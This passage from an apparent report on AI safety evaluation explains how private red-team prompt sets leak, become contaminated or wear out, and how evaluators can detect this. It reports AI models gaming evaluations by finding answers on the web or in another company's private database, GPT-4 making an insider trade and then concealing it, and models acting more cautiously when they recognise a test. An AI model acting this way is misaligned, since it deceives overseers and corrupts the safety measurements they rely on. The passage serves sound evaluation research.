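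The top tenth of submissions showed slightly more signs of overfitting, but usually less than one point. The study suggests 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting. AILuminate's official set of 12,000 prompts meets that minimum, but its individual hazard categories, with 1,000 prompts each, do not.

Averages can hide entrants who work hard to exploit the public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle-physics competition on Kaggle with almost 2,000 participants. One team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. It led the public ranking but finished eighth on the private data.

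### Language models that may have seen the questions

Contamination is a different problem, because it can raise a language model's score even if nobody tunes the model against the test. GSM8k is a public collection of school arithmetic problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a private counterpart, GSM1k, from 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from a language model. The researchers matched GSM1k to GSM8k on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers.

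Zhang and colleagues checked whether the new problems were harder. Given four old problems and one new one, people identified the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8k's release did about equally well on both sets. These checks make difficulty a much less likely explanation than it was for ImageNet.

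The worst models scored 8 points lower on the new problems. Models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on them at almost every size, while the most capable models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong models may have learned to solve such problems in general, even if they had seen some of the test questions. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company had cleaned the training data for that model alone.

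Contamination also didn't explain all of the drops. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability that each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they have trained on. The rank correlation between this probability and the size of the drop was only 0.36. One model with a large drop assigned the test a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models had trained on a few of the test problems and showed almost no drop. Developers may also have trained on similar problems or chosen among versions of a model by their GSM8k scores, so a drop on new items doesn't prove that the old ones leaked.

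More recent studies of language models have also found stable rankings, but with exceptions. *YourBench* (2025) used software to write new questions for seven subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The new questions were harder, but eight models' average scores ranked them in the same order as before. Across the 56 combinations of model and subject, though, the rank correlation between old and new scores was only 0.30. An evaluator who replaces red-team prompts might find that the overall ranking stays the same while the results for fraud or self-harm change considerably.

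*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared two models on 89 programming tasks and on altered versions of the same tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Altering a task can also make it harder, so overfitting may not explain all of these drops. The study found more direct evidence of overfitting in four base models, which are language models not yet trained to act as assistants. After answering one test question, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base would continue with other questions from the same test and their answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, this way.

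When the researchers marked every reproduced question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This penalty also removes credit for questions ERNIE could have solved unaided, so it might not come last on new questions. Still, a ranking is less trustworthy when one model has seen far more of the test than the others.

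Rewording leaked items may not solve the problem. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 groups of programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out the right one. He trained two versions of each model, giving each version the answers to a different half of the tasks. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. The gain was still 3.2 to 10.3 points when he paraphrased the tasks. Remembering arbitrary facts is very different from judging whether a request is harmful, but the result is a reason to replace a leaked prompt with one based on a new idea instead of rewording it.

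### Why ordinary tuning did less damage than the worst case

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, propose that test sets last longer because models make similar mistakes. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of photographs. With the same accuracies but independent errors, they would have agreed on only 62%. Selecting the best-scoring model causes adaptive overfitting only if some candidates are luckier than others on that test set. If all the candidates fail on mostly the same items, a lucky draw raises all their scores, and choosing the best one adds less error. For models fixed in advance, Mania and colleagues calculate that this similarity lets researchers test at least four times as many models on ImageNet with the same guarantee.

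This explanation can apply to a refusal set, since it depends only on whether two models get the same verdicts. Successive versions of a model probably agree on most prompts, although Mania and colleagues leave open whether models are as similar outside image classification. In the earlier example of 20 equally safe candidates with independent errors, the best one scored about 3 points too high on 400 prompts. If every pair of candidates agrees on 95% of the prompts, the best one scores about 1.5 points too high.

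But similarity doesn't protect against a developer who fixes reported failures. If the fixes raise a score from 90% to 100%, the old and new versions still agree on 90% of the prompts, even if the new one is no safer on other prompts.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, offer another explanation. Someone who tries to guess hidden labels from scores has a harder task when each item has many possible labels. In the worst case, with k scores, n items and m classes, the inflation is at most of order

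√(k ln n/(nm))

as long as k is small compared with n/m. Reaching a given inflation therefore takes at least about m times as many scores as m grows. Feldman and colleagues also attacked ImageNet directly, using an existing model to narrow down the likely labels. Their best attack inflated the score by only about 3 points after 5,000 queries.

A refusal set gets no such benefit, because each response is either safe or unsafe. The theorem also assumes hidden answers, which a refusal test doesn't have. The Kaggle study is more encouraging about tests with two outcomes. Forty of its competitions used AUC, which is normally applied to yes-or-no predictions, and most of them also showed little sign of overfitting.

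Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers' habits may also have protected ImageNet from overfitting. Researchers tend to build on models that beat the previous record and ignore the rest, which resembles Blum and Hardt's Ladder. A safety team that studies every failure learns much more from each test.

### What changes with adversarial prompts

The image researchers mostly used test scores to choose between models. They had no reason to train on the test photographs, which would have been cheating. AI developers, however, are expected to train against known failures. Once an evaluator hands over failed prompts, using them to improve the next model is closer to contamination than to the ordinary tuning behind the ImageNet results. The small effects found on Kaggle are therefore a reasonable guide when developers see only occasional overall scores, but not when they see the prompts.

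The stable rankings also depended on roughly equal access, since anyone working on ImageNet could use the same photographs. With a private red-team set, one developer may have received the prompts its model failed in an earlier evaluation, while a competitor received only a grade. The first developer's model could then rank higher without being safer on new requests.

A small shift in the absolute failure rate can matter for safety. AILuminate's top grade allows 12 unsafe responses in 12,000. A model with ten would qualify. If its failures rose by a third on new prompts, as the best MNIST model's errors did on the lost digits, it would have about 13 and no longer qualify.

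On the other hand, training against failures can teach a model to handle similar requests it has never seen, just as the strongest models solved new arithmetic problems. To test for this, an evaluator needs new prompts of the same difficulty, and the ImageNet dispute shows how hard these are to write years later. A safer method is to commission more prompts than the active set needs, divide them at random and lock the remainder away as the reserve set. If a model later does worse on the reserve set than on the active set by more than chance would explain, the gap is unlikely to be due to harder prompts. However, the reserve set covers only the kinds of misuse that people knew about when they wrote it.

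## How private prompts reach developers and models

A reserve set can reveal overfitting only while its prompts stay private. Prompts can be stolen, but ordinary testing also exposes them, because evaluators send them to models, report failures, hire writers and publish examples.

### Prompts in the developer's logs

To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, an evaluator normally has to send each prompt there in readable form. The developer can then store the prompt, the response and the account name. Whether any of this reaches the training data depends on the developer's terms and how carefully its staff follow them.

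In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) measured how often researchers gave OpenAI data it could train on during ChatGPT's first year. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on conversations from the ChatGPT website, but not on material sent through its API, the interface for programmers. In 90 of the 212 relevant papers surveyed, researchers had used the website, giving OpenAI about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. Users could opt out of training, but Balloccu and colleagues found no evidence that any of these researchers had.

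The survey shows what OpenAI could have trained on, which may be much more than it did. The total is also an estimate. Balloccu and colleagues assumed that a paper had used the whole dataset if it didn't mention sampling, which may overstate the exposure. They may also have undercounted, because when several papers used different amounts of the same dataset, they counted only the largest.

Most of the 90 papers in the survey dated from before OpenAI released the API in March 2023, but some researchers kept using the website until September, often because it was free. The survey couldn't cover the informal trials researchers run before an experiment, which they rarely report. Evaluators miss such trials too. A single tester can expose a prompt by trying it in a consumer chat window, even if the official test runs under strict terms.

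A developer that wants to remove test prompts from its logs may not recognise them. Evaluators often surround a prompt with instructions or alter its wording, so a search for exact copies misses it. A logged red-team prompt is also useful for training without an answer key, because the developer can tell what the right response is.

Providers are also more likely to notice red-team prompts than exam questions. MLCommons points out that sending thousands of red-team prompts through an ordinary API would trigger the provider's abuse detection. Staff who investigate misuse may then keep and study the prompts, and the company could use them to train its safety filters.

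### Failure reports, shared writers and shared generators

Evaluators also hand over prompts deliberately. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. Developers may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to make a model safer. If the evaluator sends failing transcripts, the developer's safety staff receive the prompts and responses, and will probably pass them to the people who train the next model. Removing the prompts may not help much, since a response often restates the request.

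A developer can also acquire near-copies of test prompts without any contact with the evaluator, if both hire the same writers. Truong, Wang and colleagues raise this concern about Scale AI in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* The company supplies training data to AI developers and also ranks their models with private tests on its SEAL leaderboards. Truong and colleagues argue that similar tasks could appear in the training data and the tests, giving Scale AI's clients an unfair advantage, though they don't measure the overlap. This could happen without any copying, because someone who has written 40 fraud scenarios for an evaluator is likely to write similar ones for a developer.

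Contracts can forbid prompt writers to reuse their text, but can't easily stop them from reusing their ideas. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that AILuminate's suppliers worked under strict rules on non-disclosure and on the origin of their prompts. MLCommons now plans to add volunteers from its member organisations and authenticated members of the public. This should make the prompts more varied, but more people will know some of the prompts, and some of those people may work for AI companies. MLCommons also plans to record who wrote each prompt, when and by what method. If a writer turns out to have also worked for a developer, the evaluator could use these records to find and retire all of that writer's prompts.

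An automated prompt generator can create the same overlap on a larger scale. Suppose a developer's safety team has a language model write prompts from 200 scenario templates, then uses 50,000 of them for training and 1,000 others for testing. No prompt is in both sets, so a search for duplicates finds nothing, but each template supplied about 250 training prompts. A high score shows that the trained model handles those 200 scenarios, and gives little evidence about requests that the generator never produces. The team could reduce the problem by reserving some templates for testing or by testing with prompts from a different source.

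### Published examples and models that search the web

Evaluators often print a few prompts in a report to show what the test involves. Web crawlers can collect those pages, and the next model may train on them. ISED warns that developers can also use released test items to generate more training data of the same kind, so even a few examples can expose more than their own text. It concludes that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test set to reduce contamination substantially. For sensitive datasets, it suggests publishing an account of how people made and checked the data, possibly with synthetic examples. Synthetic examples are safer than real test prompts as long as they don't come from the generator that wrote the test.

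A model with web access can also find test material while taking the test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) found that AI agents located answers on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face for about 3% of questions. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that search the web and write up what they find, and estimated that leaked material raised their scores on six public medical benchmarks by up to 4%. The estimate assumes that questions with and without leaks were equally hard.

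Search agents often found the answers to older benchmarks online. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. Exposure on that scale does not necessarily change the score much. Tongyi DeepResearch, the agent Wang and colleagues studied most closely, already answered 89% of MedQA questions correctly with web search switched off.

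*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) describes similar behaviour in tests of hacking skill by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On a public set of 40 exercises, CAISI identified three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a task with a solution from the web, and one in which o3 did. Keeping solutions off the public web may not prevent this. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models it was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark had obtained the solutions from another company's private database.

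A refusal test has no secret answers to look up, but a model that searches the web and finds its prompt in a published safety test could infer that an evaluator is testing it, and behave more cautiously than it would with a real user. None of these studies measured that effect. Searching can also expose a private prompt, because the model sends parts of it to a search engine, which can log them.

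Wang and colleagues recommend running agents in isolated environments and keeping records of the agents' searches for auditors to review. If the prompts are private, those records need the same protection. *Search-Time Data Contamination* released its complete logs so that others could check them, but releasing the logs from a private set would make its prompts public.

### What contracts, channels, markers and separate custody protect

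Under a no-logging contract, the developer agrees to process the evaluator's prompts without storing them. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write for Google DeepMind, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that no-logging arrangements and contractual safeguards have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. If the developer complies, the prompts can't reach the training data through the logs, which is the usual path. If it doesn't, the evaluator may have a legal claim. But the developer's servers still handle the prompts in readable form. The evaluator can't see whether a debugging tool or an abuse monitor has kept a copy, and Trask and colleagues warn that leaks can happen by accident. A contract that covers only incoming prompts also doesn't limit how the developer uses a failure report.

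MLCommons sends its prompts under direct agreements with providers that permit the test. Without such an agreement, a provider might block the prompts or suspend the account halfway through. The agreement can also prohibit logging. However, the provider then knows which requests belong to the test and could apply stricter filters to them, in which case the evaluator would measure a system that ordinary users never get. Sending some of the prompts from an ordinary account could reveal any difference in treatment, but it would expose those prompts to ordinary logging.

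Scale AI also excludes models that may already have seen its prompts through an API, according to Truong and colleagues. Such a rule protects a ranking of new models. But an evaluator who applied it to every later model from the same developer could use each prompt for only one test per developer, and so could no longer compare a model with its predecessor on the same set.

Marker strings, often called canary strings, are meant for test material that has reached the web. The evaluator puts a long random string in every file that contains test prompts. Before training, developers can search their collected documents for the string and discard any that contain it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on at least one file that contains it.

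A marker string helps developers find leaked prompts only if they search for it and the copies still contain it. Someone who quotes a single prompt on a forum or posts a translation will probably leave it out. Prompts in a developer's logs usually lack it too, because including it could reveal to the model that the request was a test. ISED mentions marker strings as one way to detect contamination, but says that keeping public information out of training data remains difficult.

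Under separate custody, the people who train models receive only the results and can't see the prompts. This reduces casual sharing and the number of people who could leak the set. But trainers who need transcripts to diagnose a failure will see the prompts in them, and even scores alone give trainers some information about the prompts.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology guards the images in its face-recognition tests much more strictly. Truong and colleagues describe how companies submit their algorithms and the institute tests them on images that it often keeps secret even after the evaluation ends. Evaluators can do much the same with open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. Owners of proprietary models rarely hand over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because the weights are so valuable. Trask and colleagues know of no outside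 evaluator who has received a leading model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark.

### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

Confidential computing can let an evaluator test a model without either side handing its secrets to the other. In the first trial with a proprietary model and a private benchmark, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. MLCommons supplied prompts from AILuminate's reserve set that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. Both tests used PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial in which the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic used an open model and a public dataset, so neither had real secrets at stake.

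The test took place in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the company operating the machine can't read it. The chip also contains a secret key, which it uses to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Each party can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the software it expected. Trask and colleagues set out seven steps:

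1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers the prompts and the evaluation code.
2. One party starts an enclave on a cloud service. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special control over it.
3. Each party requests the signed fingerprint, to check that the enclave is running the right software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, the parties can exchange mock versions of the model and the prompts to develop it.
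5. Each party uploads its real material and code to the enclave. It can black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. A separate tool checks that the blacked-out parts use only approved functions, which can't send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both parties approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever party they have chosen.

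In the pilot, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and had its own staff grade them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses and that the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of enclaves below 5%, citing measurements by the chip maker NVIDIA. An earlier enclave prototype on Amazon's cloud, described in *Attestable Audits* (2025), cost 21.7 times as much as ordinary processing on a graphics chip. The main bottleneck in the pilot was legal agreements and code review, but its model ran on a single graphics chip, and larger models will need encrypted connections between many chips.

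The pilot also fell short of the full procedure. Running Gemini entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so the parties couldn't inspect or restrict all of the code. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders can't reproduce the exact builds of the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint themselves.

Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model under test, so AVERI had to trust it more than an enclave's users are meant to. Isaac and colleagues' assurance that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" therefore depends partly on Google's own code and verification services. The arrangement is still much harder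 to breach, by accident or on purpose, than a promise not to keep logs.

The enclave protects prompts while the evaluator submits them and the model processes them, but it doesn't control what the evaluator tells the developer afterwards. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report containing qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers, and that nobody published a safety score. If an evaluator quotes a failed prompt in such a report, the developer receives the text that the enclave concealed. If the evaluator describes the weakness only in general terms, the wording stays secret, but the developer still learns what to work on. An evaluator therefore needs to check what the report revealed before putting prompts from a double-blind test back into the reserve set.

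### Whether outsiders can trust a secret test

Outsiders can't check whether a private test's prompts are realistic, whether its grader's verdicts are sound or whether its errors favour one company. Truong and colleagues add that an organisation that sells services to developers might shape its benchmark to suit them. Some critics therefore want evaluators to publish everything and continually add new items to deal with contamination. They argue that keeping any part hidden reduces oversight and favours companies with privileged access. But publishing all red-team prompts would give attackers usable material.

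Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private, including its prompts and answer keys, and making its design public. The design is the definition of what the benchmark measures and the evidence that its scores measure it. They also review economic models in which hiding part of a measure makes it harder for people to tailor their efforts to it. The benefit depends on the models' assumptions, especially whether people respond to a visible measure by gaming it or by really improving.

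Truong and colleagues use the example of the SAT, the US college admissions test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Truong and colleagues argue that AI tests need stricter secrecy than this. People are unlikely to memorise or widely share a whole exam, while an evaluator who tests a model through an API sends the developer the full text of every question. Answering a prompt doesn't change the model, so the greater danger is that the developer, which will train the model's successor, may now have the prompt on file.

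The proposal is less clear about scoring. Truong and colleagues count the rule for judging responses as content, which they would keep private, but count scoring criteria as part of the design, which they would publish. MLCommons withholds the details of its grader, whereas ISED wants evaluators to disclose the instructions for graders and the version of any language model that does the grading. An evaluator could compromise by publishing the definition of forbidden help and the grader's measured error rates, but not the grader itself.

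ISED also asks evaluators to disclose their relationships with developers. MINT Research reports that AVERI took no payment for the Gemini test and refuses cash from leading AI companies. AVERI does accept free API use from several of them, including Google DeepMind, whose model it was testing. Disclosure lets readers take that interest into account, though it doesn't remove it.

Outsiders can't tell whether a particular score is correct, even if the design is public and no one has a conflict of interest. *Attestable Audits* proposes that the enclave sign the result and the parties publish it in a public registry. Users could then verify, without seeing the prompts, that the agreed code produced the score from the agreed model and dataset. They still wouldn't know whether the prompts were good. Someone independent would have to read them in confidence, and governments or oversight bodies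 could do this under ISED's scheme for sharing sensitive details.

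## Telling a worn-out prompt set from a safer model

Evaluators often can't trace exposure directly, but they can look for its effects in the scores.

Suppose a model's safe-response rate on a private prompt set rises from 90% to 95% in a year. Several explanations fit that rise, but we would expect different results on other tests depending on which is true.

| Explanation | Score on new prompts of equal difficulty | Other evidence to look for |
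|---|---|---|
| The model is safer | Rises as much as on the old prompts | The model still answers harmless requests |
| The set leaked, or the developer tuned against it | Rises less, or not at all | Models without access show no such gap |
| The prompts are too easy | Close to the maximum | Models that score alike here differ on harder prompts |
| The model refuses more of everything | Rises as much | The model also refuses more harmless requests |
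| The model recognises tests | Rises as much | The model is less cautious when a request looks like ordinary use |

A model may become safer and also gain two points because prompts leaked, so evaluators need to estimate the size of each effect.

### Comparing old prompts with new twins

To measure how much of a score comes from exposure, the evaluator writes a twin for each old prompt. The twin has the same hazard category, type of request and user's voice, but a new scenario. A model that handles such requests in general should do about equally well on both sets. The new set may still be harder, as the ImageNet replications showed, so the evaluator also runs both sets on a reference model, a frozen model that can't have seen the old prompts. A gap in the reference model's scores must come from difficulty or chance, and the evaluator subtracts it:

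inflation = (T_old − T_new) − (R_old − R_new),

where T is the tested model's safe-response rate and R is the reference model's. Suppose the tested model scores 96% on the old set and 88% on the new one, while the reference model scores 90% and 87%. The gaps are 8 and 3 points, so the old set overstates the tested model's safety by an estimated 5 points.

A suitable reference model has open weights that its developer released before anyone wrote the old prompts. The evaluator can run it on a private machine without exposing the twins. Sending the twins to the tested model may well expose them if that model runs on its developer's servers.

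Chance limits what the comparison can find. With 500 prompts in each set and failures on 5% of them, each of the four rates has a standard error of

√(0.05 × 0.95/500) ≈ 1 percentage point.

If the four errors are independent, their variances add, and the estimated inflation has a standard error of about 2 points. An evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm has at least an 80% chance of detecting inflation only if it is about 5.5 points (about 2.8 standard errors) or more.

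If a model's true failure rate on such prompts is 5%, leaks can lower its measured rate by at most 5 points, even if every old prompt has leaked. If a tenth of them leaked and the model now passes those, the rate falls by half a point, and the evaluator would need about 60,000 prompts per set to detect that reliably. Even 12,000 per set would reliably detect only gaps between the old and new sets of 1.1 points or more. An evaluator who finds no significant gap with 500 prompts per set has not shown that the old set is sound, because an estimated gap of 1 point would be compatible with a true gap anywhere from −3 to +5 points.

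Evaluators can make the comparison more sensitive with less work than writing thousands of prompts. If the tested and reference models tend to fail on the same prompts, part of the chance error cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between their verdicts, the smallest gap that 500 prompts can reliably reveal falls to 3.9 points. Harder prompts also help, because a leak can then raise the score by more. If both models fail on 30% of the prompts, the detectable gap grows to about 11.5 points, but a full leak would raise the score by 30 points, so the comparison could find a leak of roughly 40% of the set.

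Subtraction also works only if harder prompts lower both models' scores by the same number of points. Suppose the reference model falls from 70% to 60% while the tested model scores 98% on both sets. The formula gives −10 points, although a model so close to the maximum may have had little room to fall. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, avoid this problem by running about 20 reference models on both sets and fitting a curve that predicts a model's old-set score from its new-set score. The inflation is the tested model's actual score on the old set minus the predicted one. In their illustration, a model that scores 60% on the new set is predicted to get 37% on the old one but gets 72%, so the inflation is 35 points. They then resample the reference models and the test items to work out how uncertain the estimate is.

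The method was checked on models deliberately trained on items from four public benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. It detected 98% of the models whose gains didn't carry over to new items, while the best method that looked for traces of the items detected 71%. None of the benchmarks measured safety, and a red-team evaluator may struggle to find 20 models that score close to the one being tested.

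The choice of reference model can also make the formula show inflation where there is none. Red-teamers often keep the prompts that succeed against some existing model. If that model later serves as the reference, it will do worse on the old set than on the new one because the old prompts were selected for succeeding against it. Suppose it scores 60% on the old set and 80% on the new one, while the tested model scores 95% on both. The formula gives 20 points of inflation when the true figure is zero.

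The comparison can also miss overfitting. If the twins come from a generator that the developer uses for training, the tested model may do equally well on both sets and still fail on requests from other sources. Even when the comparison finds a gap, the evaluator doesn't know whether a leak, a failure report or repeated tuning caused it.

An evaluator who reports failures to the developer can test for that cause directly. Suppose a model fails on 80 prompts and the evaluator reports 40 of them, chosen at random. If the next model passes 38 of the reported prompts and 22 of the withheld ones, the pass rates differ by 40 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9. The developer has made the model safer in general, but many of the fixes work only on the reported prompts. Some prompts that fail once will pass on a second try, but this affects both halves equally.

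### Paraphrases and memorised text

Twins take a lot of work to write because each one needs a new scenario. In a paraphrase test, the evaluator instead rewords the old prompts, keeps the requests the same and compares the verdicts. A large drop in refusals suggests that the model has learned to refuse particular wordings.

If the model scores the same on the paraphrases, the set may still have leaked. In Singh's experiment with leaked programming answers, most of the gain remained after paraphrasing. Rewording can also change a score without any leak. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 36 models questions about whether they were under developer oversight, then reworded the questions neutrally. Thirteen models did significantly worse, and average accuracy fell by about 5 points. Paraphrase tests therefore need a reference model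 as much as twin sets do.

The Aithos Foundation applied the method to a single prompt about insider trading that other researchers had published in November 2023. Libert and Henselmans (2026) summarise the results in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View*, and Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* gives the details. The foundation wrote 200 variants, some close to the original in length and others much shorter or longer, and ran each one 100 times on each model. Claude Sonnet 4 never made the illegal trade. Qwen 3 almost never made it on much shorter variants, but did in about 31% of runs with the published wording. LLaMA 3.3 also behaved well on much shorter variants, but failed more than 85% of the time on the published prompt.

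If exposure caused these failures, contamination can make a model look less safe as well as safer. The original publication described GPT-4 making the trade and then concealing it, and a model trained on such accounts could learn to repeat the behaviour, though Aithos didn't test this explanation. Evaluators should treat a large negative result from the twin formula as a possible sign of contamination too.

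The evidence that exposure was the cause is weak. Claude Haiku 3, which should not have had access to the published prompt, also failed more often on it and on variants of similar length. Aithos suggests that the prompt's length and structure may provoke failures. Qwen 3's results fit that explanation, because it failed about as often on reworded variants of similar length as on the original. The write-up also contradicts itself about LLaMA 3.3, reporting in one place that the model refused nearly all much longer variants and in another that it often failed on them. Running each variant 100 times gives a precise result for this one scenario but doesn't show how often other published prompts behave the same way.

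Memorisation tests can give more direct evidence of a leak. The evaluator gives a model the first half of a private prompt and checks whether it can supply the rest, or measures the probability the model assigns to the full text. The evaluator compares the results with those for unused prompts from the reserve set. If the prompts were divided between the active and reserve sets at random, a model that has seen neither should assign similar probabilities to both.

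A model that completes a long private prompt word for word has almost certainly trained on it. Failing to complete the prompt doesn't rule out training, because the model may have learned from it without storing its exact text, or may refuse to continue a harmful request. If the developer only tuned against scores, the model has no prompt text to reproduce. Dekoninck and colleagues add that developers can easily evade such tests, and that the tests don't show how much exposure raised the score. Most of the tests they tried also needed a separate detection threshold for each model and benchmark, which the evaluator can set only with items known to be clean.

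### Prompts that no longer separate models

The evaluator has to look at the results for each prompt to find out whether prompts have become too easy. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) compares paired results with the McNemar test, which, like REUSE, counts only the prompts on which the two verdicts differ.

Suppose two models get different verdicts on only five of 500 prompts. Even if the same model does better on all five, the result isn't significant at the usual 5% level, because a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. With six such prompts, only a 6–0 split would be significant. An evaluator who counts the prompts with differing verdicts after each release can see the set becoming less useful for comparing models long before the average score reaches 100%.

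The evaluator can also calculate the share of models that pass each prompt. If every model passes or every model fails, the prompt doesn't distinguish between them. For the other prompts, the evaluator checks whether models with higher scores on the rest of the set pass more often. If the higher-scoring models fail more often, the grader may be making mistakes or the request may be ambiguous. Item response theory makes this analysis more precise by estimating each prompt's difficulty and each model's safety together.

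Prompts that most models fail still help developers find what to repair. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran 1,445 prompts on ten guardrail models, which screen requests before a chatbot receives them. On 291 of the prompts, at least seven of the ten models were wrong. Retiring those prompts would raise the average score but hide a weakness that most of the models share.

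A few passes don't show that a prompt has become too easy. If ten models each pass it once, the failure rate could still be as high as about 26%. After 100 passes, that limit falls to about 3%. These figures hold only if the runs are independent and equally likely to fail, so an evaluator needs many runs across different model families.

Results on individual prompts can also help show whether models pass a prompt because it has become easy or because developers have seen it. If only one developer's models start passing a prompt soon after that developer received a failure report, the developer probably fixed that specific failure. If models from several developers without access to the prompt start passing it, the prompt has probably become easy, though a leak on the public web could reach all of those developers and produce the same pattern.

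### Guardrail models on new prompts

Young's main experiment compared 1,300 prompts from public datasets with 145 he wrote for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that models may have overfitted to public benchmarks or trained on them.

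However, the two sets had different proportions of harmless prompts, which a guardrail should let through. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones. A guardrail that blocked nothing would therefore score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of more than 30 points without any contamination.

Young's published totals allow an estimate of how the models did on harmful prompts alone. LlamaGuard-3-8B's overall score fell by 26 points on the new prompts, but it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19–27% of the harmful new ones, so the drop came from a different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only 29–36% of the harmful new ones, so the mix doesn't explain its drop.

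Even that drop may not be due to contamination. The public prompts mostly made openly harmful requests, while Young's presented them as corporate or research work. The models may have found the new style harder even if they had never seen the old prompts. Young also wrote his prompts in styles he expected to succeed, and he puts the margin of error for the new set at 8.2 points. He acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination. A better comparison would include new prompts in the old, direct style and a reference model that predates the public datasets.

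A small gap in detection rates between the two sets isn't necessarily a good sign, because a guardrail that flagged half of all prompts at random would show no gap. Granite-Guardian caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set.

Young also varied the instructions that told each guardrail how to classify a prompt. Qwen3Guard's accuracy changed by only 1.0 point across seven versions. He suggests that such stability may indicate how well a model handles new prompts, but in his own tests the same model had the largest drop on the new set. Changing the text around old prompts therefore does not replace testing with new ones.

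### Prompts from a generator not used in training

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether a model's safety training carries over to prompts from an unfamiliar attacker model. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by other AI models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. Half the prompts in each category came from one attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data.

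If Astra does as well on the half written by the unfamiliar generator as on the other half, its training has carried over. If it does worse, it may have learned patterns specific to the generators used in training, or the unfamiliar generator may write stronger attacks. To tell which, OpenAI would need a reference model that hadn't been trained against any of the attackers. Earlier GPT models are poor candidates because the attackers were trying to defeat them. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, compared with 97.3% for Astra.

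OpenAI published only the combined rates, which ranged from 91.5% for cybersecurity to 98.3% for severe violence. Astra's cybersecurity rate could be 91.5% on both halves, or as low as 83% on the held-out attacker's half if it refused every prompt in the other. The combined rate has a margin of error of about 3 points, so each half alone would have a margin of about 4. Separate results would therefore show a large gap between the halves, but a small one might not be detectable.

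The high combined rates rule out a complete failure on the held-out half. As further evidence, OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models in longer conversations with attackers that adjusted to its answers. These attackers were also held out, and OpenAI describes them as "quite different" from those used in training.

But both halves of the fixed set cover the same risk areas, so Astra's results are weak evidence about other kinds of misuse or about human attackers. The design also works only as long as the generator stays out of training. If OpenAI uses that generator's successful prompts to fix the model, later models may learn its patterns too, and the test will need a new generator.

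### Why new prompts don't stop a model from recognising a test

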